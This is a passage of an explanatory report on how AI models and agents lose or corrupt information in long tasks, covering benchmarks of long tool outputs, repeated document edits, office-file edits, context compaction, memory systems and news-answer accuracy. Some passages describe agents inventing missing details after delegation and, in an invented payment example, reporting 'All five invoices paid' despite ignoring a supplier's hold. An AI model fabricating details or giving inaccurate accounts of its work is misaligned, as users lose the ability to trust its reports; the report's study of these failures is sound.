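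The benchmark has 15 tasks of this kind, which run on simulated versions of services such as email, calendars and databases. The researchers kept the instructions the same but added data, so that an agent had to read between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens of tool output to see everything relevant. They tested seven lengths and ran five random versions of every task at each, which made 75 runs per model at each length. A run succeeded only if the final files and records matched the correct ones. The last column shows the results when models could call the tools from a program they had written.

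| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 128K, tools called from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 24.0 |

Three other openly available models fell from between 69% and 76% at the shortest length to 5% or less at the longest.

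Some of this decline comes from input truncation. The harness dropped the oldest part of the history when it exceeded a model's context window, and DeepSeek's window held only 130,000 tokens. Truncation doesn't explain GPT-5.2's results, because its window held 400,000 tokens and it used an average of 141,000 on the 128K tasks.

Zeng and colleagues don't report how many failures came from stopping early, but they found that for most models, the number of tool calls levelled off once there were about 96,000 tokens to read, even though the amount of data kept growing. This suggests that the shop case wasn't isolated. In another run, an agent compiling an exam timetable read the announcements on a course website but ignored the exam details in emails, so its timetable was incomplete. Other failures didn't involve missing items. One was a substitution, in which an agent correctly read a machine's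 vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

Calling the tools from code raised accuracy for all four models in the table. A program can request every page and return only the matching products to the model. Anthropic's own version of this feature raised Claude's score further, to 49.3%, but the score fell to 26.7% when Claude ran inside Anthropic's ready-made agent framework. In some of those runs, Claude delegated work to subagents without giving them the tools they needed, and later invented some of the missing details.

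### Asking a model to check for completeness

One safeguard is to ask the model whether it has left anything out. The best evidence on this comes from a closely related task, in which one model checks another's work. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare a doctor's notes with the transcript of the consultation, a check their own company runs commercially. They built 495 pairs of notes, each containing a verified note and a copy with a single error. They removed a fact in 293 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202.

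They tried eight versions of the check, varying the question, the answer format and the number of attempts. When facts had been added or altered, the model rated the faulty note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, it did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. This is better evidence than AbsenceBench that omissions are harder to detect than additions, because the added facts were clinical content, whereas AbsenceBench added lines about Harry Potter.

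In real use there is no correct twin to compare with. The table shows how often different methods flagged a single note.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the note is accurate | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Ask whether the note is accurate and complete | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| List the facts in the transcript, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
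| List and check the facts in a single prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking about completeness mainly made the model flag more notes, both complete and incomplete. The check became more useful when the model first listed the facts and then looked for each one in the note, because it could search for specific facts instead of having to notice what was missing.

Even then, a pass is weak evidence that nothing is missing. If 10% of notes have an omission, a note that passes the simple question about accuracy and completeness still has a 9% chance of having one. With the best method in the table, the chance is 7%. Both list-based methods also failed when the deleted fact appeared again elsewhere in the note. A check of the ledger could fail in a similar way, because INV-4417 has the same supplier and amount as the missing INV-4431.

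Fox and colleagues didn't let the models reason in the eight basic checks, which probably understates what current models can do. Without reasoning, the single prompt in the last row ranked 55% of the omission pairs correctly, little better than chance. With one of the basic prompts, a Gemini model that couldn't run without reasoning flagged 19% to 21% of notes with an omission and at most 4% of correct ones. But it was still far worse at telling faulty notes from their twins when the error was an omission (68%) than when it was another kind of error (96%).

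Neither this study nor AbsenceBench tested whether a model checking its own output in the same conversation would do better or worse than these judges. For structured data, there is little reason to rely on a model's check. Fu and colleagues note that a simple program could solve their whole benchmark, and a simple program could also compare the invoice numbers in a payment file with those in the ledger. A model with tools can write and run that comparison, as long as the program reads both original files rather than numbers the model has typed in.

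## Simulated document editing over many steps

A program can check a payment file against its source ledger because every entry should match. When a model reorganises or rewrites a document, however, there is usually no correct version to compare the result with. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid the need for one by using a round-trip test, which applies an edit and then its inverse, and compares the result with the original. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, simulates a user who has a model edit the same document repeatedly without checking the changes.

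### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

One of the test documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A model that made no errors would reproduce the original ledger.

The researchers then give the model another pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back, and apply it to whatever the last pair produced. After ten round trips the model has made 20 edits. The reconstruction score after *k* edits is

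RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

Here *s* is the original document, *ŝ* is the version after *k* edits (*k*/2 round trips), and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. General measures of text similarity track these errors poorly, so the researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each type of document. The recipe program gives 40% of the weight to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients does not.

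DELEGATE-52 covers 52 fields, including accounting, subtitles, crystallography and Python programming. It has 310 real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, most with 5 to 10 pairs of edits. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are related files it doesn't need. For the Hack Club document, these include a chart of accounts and an expense policy.

One objection to this method is that people rarely split a ledger just to merge it again. Because each edit needs an inverse, the method also excludes common edits that discard information, such as shortening a text. The researchers included some of these edits by having the model save the lost information, such as the original order of the sections, in an extra file.

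Reversible edits also allow a shortcut, since a model that returned the document unchanged both times would score 100%. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 edits. Models attempted at least part of the edit in 93.8% of cases, including 16.7% in which they attempted only part. A partial edit is probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high. The scores measure how well a document survives editing, not how well the model carried out the edits.

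*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) studies briefs that pass from one AI agent to the next. A program writes each brief from twelve known facts, such as quantities and deadlines, and the researchers check later versions against those facts. This method needs no reversible edits and works for a chain of any length, but it checks only the listed facts, whereas a round-trip test can compare the whole document.

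### Scores after 20 edits

The table gives the average reconstruction score of all 19 models as a percentage. The last column shows the share of runs in which the score fell by at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | 2 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
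| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 60.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 53.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 68.8 |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5 |
| o3 | 85.2 | 58.1 | 48.2 | 79.1 |
| o1 | 86.4 | 57.6 | 48.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.3 | 56.4 | 46.8 | 77.8 |
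| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3 | 55.2 | 45.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 80.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 85.8 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 73.1 | 25.0 | 19.2 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 97.2 |

The three best models lost an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 edits, and the average across all 19 models was about half. The 25% measures how much of a document the models damaged, not how often they damaged one, so the technology news site IT Brew was wrong to report that models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time".

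Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 fields. More than 80% of the combinations of model and field ended with a score of 80% or below.

The newest model in the table dates from March 2026, so the results don't cover later ones such as GPT-6 Astra. Scores had been rising quickly. GPT-5.4 scored 71.5%, while the version of GPT-4o in the table, released 16 months earlier, scored 14.7%. Current models may well do better than any in the table.

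Laban and colleagues also warn that short tests don't always predict the results of long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after two edits, but 16 points apart after 20. Still, the models ranked in nearly the same order after two edits as after 20 (the rank correlation is 0.97, where 1 is an identical order). A short test is therefore a reasonable way to choose between models whose scores are far apart, but it is much less useful for estimating how much damage the chosen model will do.

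### Larger documents and longer runs

To isolate the effect of document size, the researchers cut five documents made up of lists, including a ledger and a calendar, from about 10,000 tokens to several shorter lengths. GPT-5.4 then made the same edits to every version, with no distractors. After two edits, it scored 97.3% on the 1,000-token versions and 90.1% on the 10,000-token ones. After 20 edits, the scores were 91.4% and 59.9%.

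The score reflects the share of the content that survives, so a longer document wouldn't score lower just because it has more entries to damage. The model must have become less reliable per entry as the documents grew. The intermediate results are noisy because each is an average over only five documents. After two edits, for example, the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 4,000-token ones.

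Distractors also did most of their harm in the later edits. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. Three older GPT models gained 2.8 to 8.4 points by the end. Giving the model only the files it needs is therefore a simple precaution, although the benefit might not show in a test of one or two edits.

The researchers extended some runs to 100 edits. GPT-5.4 ended at 58.7% and GPT-4.1 at 33.3%. The damage slowed over time, although the researchers' description of the errors as compounding could suggest that it sped up. GPT-5.4 lost 20 points in the first 10 edits and 21 points in the next 90. In the main experiment, it lost 5.7% in the first round trip. Losing the same share of what remained in every round trip would have left 56% after ten (0.943^10), but the actual score was 71.5%.

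Part of the reason is that most documents have fewer than ten edit pairs, so the later steps repeat earlier ones. Repeating an edit seems to do little further damage. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% after 20 edits when it repeated a single pair, but 66.9% when the pairs varied. An office that keeps asking for new kinds of edits could therefore lose more than the 100-edit runs suggest.

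### A few large failures

Most of the loss came from what Laban and colleagues call critical failures, round trips in which the score fell by at least 10 points. These accounted for 81% of the total loss for GPT-5.4, 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and up to 97% for the weakest models. Many other round trips left the documents almost undamaged.

Few documents therefore ended up close to the average. Only 38% of Gemini's runs had a critical failure, but these failures lowered the average score across all runs by 19.2 points, so each affected run must have lost about 50 points. Smaller drops took off only about 3 points per run, so the remaining documents, roughly three in five, suffered little damage.

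Independent errors are unlikely to explain this pattern. Suppose a ledger has 200 entries and GPT-5.4 damages each one with probability 5.7%, its average loss in the first round trip. If the errors were independent, it would damage about 11 entries in a typical run, and 20 or more (a loss of at least 10 points) in only about one run in 100. But 13.9% of its runs lost at least 10 points in the first round trip. Damage to one entry must often come with damage to others, as it would if the model put a whole category of expenses in the wrong file.

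Failures also cluster in particular documents. By the end, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had had a critical failure, compared with the 78% expected if every round trip carried the same 13.9% risk. Some combinations of document and edit are evidently much riskier than others, and they tend to fail early, which helps explain why the losses slow down.

The damage here is concentrated in a minority of the documents, so the share of undamaged documents can't be calculated from the average loss. The simple formula for long documents, which multiplies the success rate once for each line, would give far too low an estimate. A tester has to count the undamaged documents directly.

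The remaining drops, each of less than 10 points, still lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 6 points per run. That is equivalent to about a dozen wrong entries in a ledger of 200, which a user could easily overlook.

### Missing entries and wrong entries

To find out what kind of damage models do, Laban and colleagues counted the entries before and after each round trip in 38 of the 52 fields. They split the loss into two parts:

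coverage = min(entries in the result / entries in the original, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

Suppose a model returns four lines of the five-line ledger, one with a wrong amount, and each correct line adds 0.2 to the score. Coverage is 0.8 and the score is 0.6, so deletion and corruption each lower the score by 0.2.

Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the loss for these stronger models came from errors in entries they kept.

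The method can mistake deletion for corruption, because it attributes a missing entry entirely to corruption when a duplicate keeps the total number of entries unchanged. In a second analysis, the researchers sorted individual failures by type and found that deletion made up 28% of the failures of Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% of those of GPT-4o. This difference is in the same direction as in the first analysis but much smaller, partly because the second analysis counts failures and ignores how much content each one destroyed. It also classes syntax errors and skipped reverse edits as corruption, though a user might still be able to recover the content.

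Shanti Greene, head of data science at the software company AnswerRocket, recommended in an interview with IT Brew that companies check the word count of documents that shouldn't change. Comparing word counts would catch many of the deletions typical of weaker models, but it would miss a changed amount or a date on the wrong invoice, which are closer to the errors that frontier models make.

### Editing with tools

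Laban and colleagues built a simple harness in which four GPT models could read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four did worse with these tools than without them, by about 6 points on average, even though a program can move a ledger entry from one file to another without retyping it. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without, while GPT-4.1 scored 40.4% with tools and 49.5% without.

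Running code would have helped, but GPT-4.1 did so for only 10% of its changes to files, and GPT-5.4 for 45%. For most of the other changes, the models wrote the files out themselves, which carries the same risk of copying errors as working without tools. The harness had no command for replacing a single passage. With tools, the models also processed two to five times as much input.

The choice of tasks also put tools at a disadvantage. The researchers excluded anything that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because they didn't consider it representative of what people delegate to a model. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the advice to use a program for exact copying. It is also compatible with the LOCA-bench experiments, where calling tools from code helped agents collect data from many pages. That task mainly required reading everything, while DELEGATE-52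 requires a model to understand a document and rewrite it.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response to discussion of the study, cautions against treating this harness as representative of production systems. It argues that such systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. This is plausible, but the response gives no measurements of a system that does so, and Microsoft sells AI products for office work. The response also describes the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure task success. Laban likewise told IT Brew that the scores don't reflect business outcomes.

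A better harness can make a large difference. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, describes one that maps the connections within a document, such as a paragraph that refers to a figure or relies on an earlier definition. When a user asks for a change, the harness gives the model the passage and the parts connected to it, then checks that references and terms still match after the edit. Across six models, average consistency rose from 56.6% to 76.5%, and the share of edits that met every criterion rose from 41% to 78%.

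These figures can't be compared with those of DELEGATE-52, because most of the tests involved one edit, the longest sequences had only three to five, and the newest model was GPT-5.2. The baseline method changed only the passage the user had named, which may have put it at a disadvantage when other passages needed updating. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared harnesses on 300 workflow tasks and found that the effect of changing the harness depended on the model.

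### Python, prose and repetition

Python files remained almost intact after the editing. Of the 19 models, 17 still scored at least 98% after 20 edits, and Microsoft puts the average loss at less than 1%. This shows that the test's long series of reversible edits doesn't inevitably ruin a document.

Laban and colleagues connect the result to training. Code is well suited to reinforcement learning because developers can run a program to check whether it works. But the models Haque and colleagues tested lost many numbers when they typed long lists of constants into programs, so data isn't necessarily safe in a Python file.

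Structured files generally did better than prose, though not always. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, science and engineering documents averaged 97.3%, code and configuration files 95.6%, and everyday documents such as recipes 89.9%. Structured records, the category that includes the Hack Club ledger, averaged 91.5%, less than creative and media files.

Documents with more repetition also scored higher, though the effect was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. This appears to be the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found when they varied only the amount of repetition in strings of a fixed length. However, the repetitive documents in DELEGATE-52 also tend to be in formats designed for machines, which may be easier for models for other reasons.

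The documents in DELEGATE-52 also had far less repetition than the strings that caused the most trouble in the copying experiments. On average, 3% to 7% of their five-word sequences occurred more than once, depending on the category, whereas the strings consisted almost entirely of repeats. In a structured file, the repeated parts are often field names and punctuation, which may help the model by showing where each entry begins. The distinct values between them let it keep track of its position. Good scores on such files therefore don't show that a model can safely copy a column of nearly identical values.

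### Ordinary requests in office files

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) describes OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 requests to change existing spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. The model never has to undo its work. One request is to correct California's electricity total for January, which has two digits in the wrong order (20,705,477 instead of 20,075,477). The corrected figure has to appear in the workbook, the chart in the slides and the related conclusions, while the source records and the figures for other states and months must stay the same.

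An edit passes only if it passes every check:

*A* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ

Each *c* is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. The checks cover both the requested changes and the content that should stay the same. The researchers tested WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex, with the model listed as gpt-6-sol in the Codex records. They finalized the results on 26 September 2026.

| Product | Easy tasks passed | Medium tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | Hard tasks with usable files | Average partial score, hard tasks |
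|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 43 of 50 | 37 of 70 | 0 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 45.9 |
| Doubao | 29 of 50 | 35 of 70 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 43.5 |
| Codex | 42 of 50 | 44 of 70 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 51.3 |

No product passed a hard task, although nearly all the files opened normally. These tasks involve spreadsheets with at least 160,000 rows, presentations with more than 100 slides and a text document of at least 86 pages. Each task also requires a product to pass about 40 checks, so one that passed each check independently 95% of the time would pass only about 13% of such tasks. This strictness can't fully explain the failures, because average partial scores were only around half of the maximum. None of the scored hard outputs contained every requested change, regardless of any damage to other content.

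Many of the failures were silent. Codex made every requested change in the easy tasks but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible. In a medium-difficulty task, WorkBuddy entered the right average but apparently replaced the formula with a fixed number, so the cell would no longer update with new data. In another, it correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but left out the condition, from the same sentence, that the supplier must first send a valid invoice.

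The results show that recent commercial products with their own tools can still make unwanted changes to a file in one step. Each task is a single request, so the results don't show how damage builds up over many edits. The comparison between products is weaker, because the number of attempts and the way the researchers selected outputs differed. The hard tasks also reuse just four sets of source material.

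The checks can be wrong. In one medium task, Codex put the exact approved figure in a chart, and the scoring program rejected it because the reference answer had been rounded. In another, the program rejected a note that excluded cancelled flights because the note didn't use the expected phrase. Wu and Wu haven't yet compared the program's results with human reviewers' judgments, so some of the rejected files may be good enough to use.

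## Agents that summarise their own history

On a long task, an agent's history of tool results and decisions often outgrows its context window. Many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a shorter summary. The agent then relies on a model's account of what it has done. Someone who has a model edit a ledger can check the result against the original file, but the agent no longer has the original history in its input.

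### How a constraint disappears

Compaction usually takes four steps:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the history. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a setting for the number that triggers compaction in Codex, the company's coding agent.
2. When the history reaches that number, the harness asks a model to summarise it.
3. The harness replaces the history with the summary, but may keep some parts word for word. According to *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, a set of personal notes on the software, Codex keeps all the user's messages.
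4. The agent continues from the summary and whatever else the harness kept.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the five invoices in the ledger.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the ledger | Five invoices, total 6,115.75 |
| 2 | It reads the suppliers' emails | Corvo Freight: "Please hold INV-4423 until we confirm our new bank account" |
| 3 | It pays INV-4417 and INV-4418 | Both payments succeed |
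| Compaction | The model writes a summary | "Five invoices, total 6,115.75. Supplier emails read. INV-4417 and INV-4418 paid. Still to pay: INV-4423, INV-4431, INV-4436." |
| 4 | The agent pays the other three | All payments succeed, one of them to Corvo Freight's old account |
| 5 | It reports to the user | "All five invoices paid" |

Every fact in the summary is correct, but Corvo Freight's request is missing and nothing shows that it ever existed. The agent therefore has no reason to stop at INV-4423. Keeping the user's messages wouldn't have helped, because the request came from an email that the agent read with a tool.

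### Continuing from a summary

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how often an agent can still finish a task after compaction. They started with tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its attempts, each taking at least eight rounds of work. This left 79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks from an internal collection. The test then had three steps:

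1. The researchers took one successful run of *T* actions and cut it after *b* actions, which was 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through.
2. The model under test, called the compactor, summarised the history before the cut in about 10% of its original length. The task instruction stayed word for word.
3. The same agent continued from the summary, with its files as they were at the cut. It had at most *T* − *b* further actions, the number the successful run had needed.

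The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 for searches and repairs, and GPT-5.5 for office tasks. Within each type of task, only the compactor changed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed after compaction.

| Compactor | Searches | Software repairs | Office tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
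| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3 | 72.4 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| HY3 | 44.3 | 72.9 | 40.0 | 57.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 39.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 34.2 | 77.1 | 32.0 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 32.9 | 75.0 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2 | 70.8 | 16.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 31.6 | 66.7 | 32.0 | 48.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6 | 67.7 | 8.0 | 46.0 |

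Failure rates therefore ranged from 31.5% to 54% and averaged 43.3%. Compaction probably caused only some of these failures, because an agent with its full history would also fail if it needed one more action than the successful run. Chen and colleagues compare the scores with the original three attempts, not with agents that kept their full history under the same limit.

The scores separate the best compactors from the worst, but not from those ranked close to them. For example, the 95% ranges for Claude Opus 5 (62.0% to 74.5%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (59.0% to 72.0%) overlap. Each score is also supposed to be an average over three continuations per task, so the totals should often include thirds of a task. However, for every compactor except DeepSeek V4 Pro, all the scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so each task may in effect have counted as a single pass or fail.

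A more informative comparison is with agents that received only the task and the files as they stood at the cut, with no history or summary. The figures for agents with a summary are averages over the twelve compactors.

| Task and information | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, no summary | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Searches, with summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Software repairs, no summary | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
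| Software repairs, with summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

In a web search, everything the agent has learned is in its history, so a later cut puts more at risk, whereas in a software repair much of the progress is already in the files. When the agent had edited a file before the cut, it completed 86.9% of the repairs, compared with 53.0% when it hadn't. The length of the history made almost no difference within each kind of task. An agent that saves its results to a file as it works therefore risks losing less in compaction.

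A summary can even help. In one search, the agent had found no promising candidate after 145 rounds, and the original run needed another 49 actions to find the answer. When the agent continued from summaries instead, it succeeded with eleven of the twelve, taking a median of 14 actions in the successful runs. In its summary, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out an article from the search results that the agent had never opened. Qwen 3.7 Plus included a false clue from a spam page in its summary, but the agent still found the answer.

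### Six kinds of error in a summary

Chen and colleagues sorted the errors in the summaries into six types and divided the failed continuations into two groups. In early failures, the agent stopped before its actions ran out, for example by submitting a wrong answer. In the other group, it used up all its actions. The last two columns give the percentage of continuations in each group whose summary contained that type of error. A summary can contain several types of error. The examples are invented.

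| Error | Example from the payment task | Early failures | Actions used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission: an important fact or identifier is missing | Corvo Freight's new account number is missing | 47.8 | 48.8 |
| Factual distortion: a statement contradicts the history | INV-4418 appears as 840.00 instead of 480.00 | 40.3 | 35.2 |
| Premature commitment: an open question appears as settled | "The new account is genuine", when the agent hadn't confirmed it | 56.7 | 46.0 |
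| Lost resolution: a settled question is missing or open again | "Check whether INV-4431 is a duplicate", after the agent had ruled this out | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Loss of progress: finished or pending work is missing or wrong | The payment of INV-4418 is missing | 55.2 | 44.6 |
| Constraint or goal distortion: a restriction or target is missing or changed | The hold on INV-4423 is missing | 25.4 | 24.3 |

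For each task, GPT-5.6 Sol first listed what an agent would need to continue, an average of 28 items. It then looked for each item in the summaries, without seeing how the continuation had ended. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. The researchers checked some of this work by hand but don't report how often they agreed with it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the twelve compactors, so it judged its own summaries along with the others.

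The percentages cover only failed continuations. Without the same figures for successful ones, they can't show how much each error raises the risk of failure. A gap of about ten points between the two groups could also be due to chance, because the early-failure percentages are consistent with a group of only 67 cases.

Among failed continuations, agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had a critical omission, and 13.8 points more often when it had lost progress. Repeating work wastes time in a web search, but an agent that makes payments could pay INV-4418 twice. Agents also acted on an unconfirmed assumption 10.5 points more often when the summary had distorted a constraint or goal.

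Early failures made up about 7% of all failures, or 3% of all continuations. In the other failures, the agent used up its actions, which a user would probably notice. Silent errors after compaction may not be rare in practice, though, because an agent with more actions might have submitted a wrong result. The test also misses any broken constraint that the scoring program doesn't check for.

The test differs from normal use in other ways. The software repair histories averaged only 8,800 tokens, which a real harness would rarely compact, and cutting them early left summaries of about 230 tokens. But the test compacts each history only once, whereas a long-running agent may summarise its own summaries, so losses could build up as they do over repeated edits.

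*VibeSearchBench* (2026), a test of search agents by Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and UniPat AI, used a more realistic limit of 256,000 tokens. For the five models with enough compacted runs to compare, those runs scored 8 to 12 F1 points lower than runs without compaction. GPT-5.4 averaged 25 points in runs with no compaction and 12 in runs with two or more compactions. Compaction may not be the cause, because difficult searches tend to produce longer histories, which are more likely to be compacted.

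### Where memory systems go wrong

Some agents store their history outside the context window and search it when they need something. The search may miss the relevant passage, or the model may receive the passage and still give a wrong answer.

LongMemEval tests this with 500 questions, each about a different chat history of roughly 115,000 tokens. In *Chain-of-Memory*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds the 20 messages most similar to the question and links related ones. They then examined 118 wrong answers. They don't say which system gave them, but their own system got exactly 118 wrong with the model Qwen3-32B.

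The search had failed in 30 of these cases (25.4%). The researchers call the other 88 (74.6%) reasoning failures, because the model had received the evidence. It got dates or the order of events wrong in 27 of them, miscounted in 26, overlooked something the user had implied in 15, used outdated information in 12 and invented an answer in 8. The outdated answers are a form of misretrieval, since the latest value was already in the model's input.

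*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests memory of an agent's past work instead of chats, using 451 questions about websites that an agent had used. The larger version has about 500 recorded runs per question, totalling some 115 million tokens. Each memory system selects up to 200,000 tokens, and the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, then answers from them.

Wu and colleagues classify the errors differently:

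- **Major retrieval miss:** the system returned nothing from the right kind of task.
- **Minor retrieval miss:** it found the right kind of task but not a run that contained the answer.
- **Reading error:** it returned material from a run with the answer, or the answer itself, but the model still got the question wrong.

They count two other groups separately: errors on questions about a website's recurring pitfalls, and errors on questions with a false premise. Xu and colleagues would count an invented answer to an unanswerable question as a reasoning failure, so the two sets of categories don't match.

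A reading error may still be the memory system's fault, because the system can find the right run but return the wrong screen from it. The average run has 28 recorded screens. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and one of their preliminary tests shows that the selection matters. Qwen3.5-9B answered 59.6% of the questions correctly when given the complete runs that contained the answers, and 82.5% when given only the relevant screens and some notes. Part of the difference arose because complete runs could exceed the model's context window.

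The split between retrieval and reasoning failures depends on the system. Xu and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B the whole chat history, and it got 224 of the 500 questions wrong. No search took place, so a classification based on whether the search had found the evidence would count all 224 as reasoning failures. The share of reasoning failures would be 100%, compared with 74.6% for the system that made only 118 errors. Rates per question are more useful. That system had retrieval failures on 6% of all questions and reasoning failures on 17.6%.

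Wu and colleagues also found that a model's written account of past events was a poor substitute for the original record. One of their memory systems stored the original screens, descriptions of what changed after each action, and notes on useful procedures. On the larger version of the test, this system answered 57.0% of the questions correctly. Removing the notes lowered the score to 49.9%, and removing the original screens lowered it to 33.5%. On questions about fixed details of a page, removing the screens lowered the score from 63.0% to 23.3%.

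### Notes and searchable history in Codex

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alternative to compaction in Codex that also keeps both. The agent writes notes that carry over from one context window to the next, instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. It can also search earlier context windows, including messages and tool results missing from the notes. A user thread on OpenAI's forum, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, also describes a budget that limits how much context is active and a tool that lets the model start a new window. The feature was experimental and off by default at launch, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

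OpenAI says that compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed, but its announcement includes no measurement of whether the new method loses fewer. Astra's high MRCR scores don't show whether it does, because they measure retrieval from text that is already in the context window. No independent test of the feature seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

Experiments with other models give mixed indirect evidence. Wu and colleagues had an earlier version of Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, search the recorded runs as ordinary files. It correctly answered 68.7% of the questions in the larger version, compared with 45.9% for a simple search of screens and notes, but it took about three minutes per question instead of less than a second. In *VibeSearchBench*, letting Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5 keep notes in local files changed their F1 scores by no more than half a point. Kimi also needed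 compaction about twice as often, because managing the notes took up context.

In the payment example, searchable history would keep Corvo Freight's email available even if the agent left it out of its notes. But the agent would still have to look for it, and nothing in the notes would prompt it to. A harness could make the agent search the earlier history for the supplier's name before every payment.

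## Errors reported in real pipelines

No answer key exists for a clinic's notes or a chatbot's account of the news, so a person has to compare the output with its source, which is slow. Journalists in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, said that checking a single answer could take several hours. Reviewers in field studies therefore check only a small share of what the models produce, and the error rates they report depend heavily on what they were looking for.

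### Quotes and sources in news answers

The EBU and the BBC led the study. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Then 271 journalists judged the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Each percentage in the table is a share of the answers in its row.

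| What the journalists judged | Answers | Significant issues | Lesser issues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any aspect | 2,709 | 45 | 36 |
| Sourcing | 2,709 | 31 | 25 |
| Factual accuracy | 2,709 | 17 | 31 |
| Context | 2,709 | 14 | 31 |
| Direct quotes | 1,053 | 12 | 28 |

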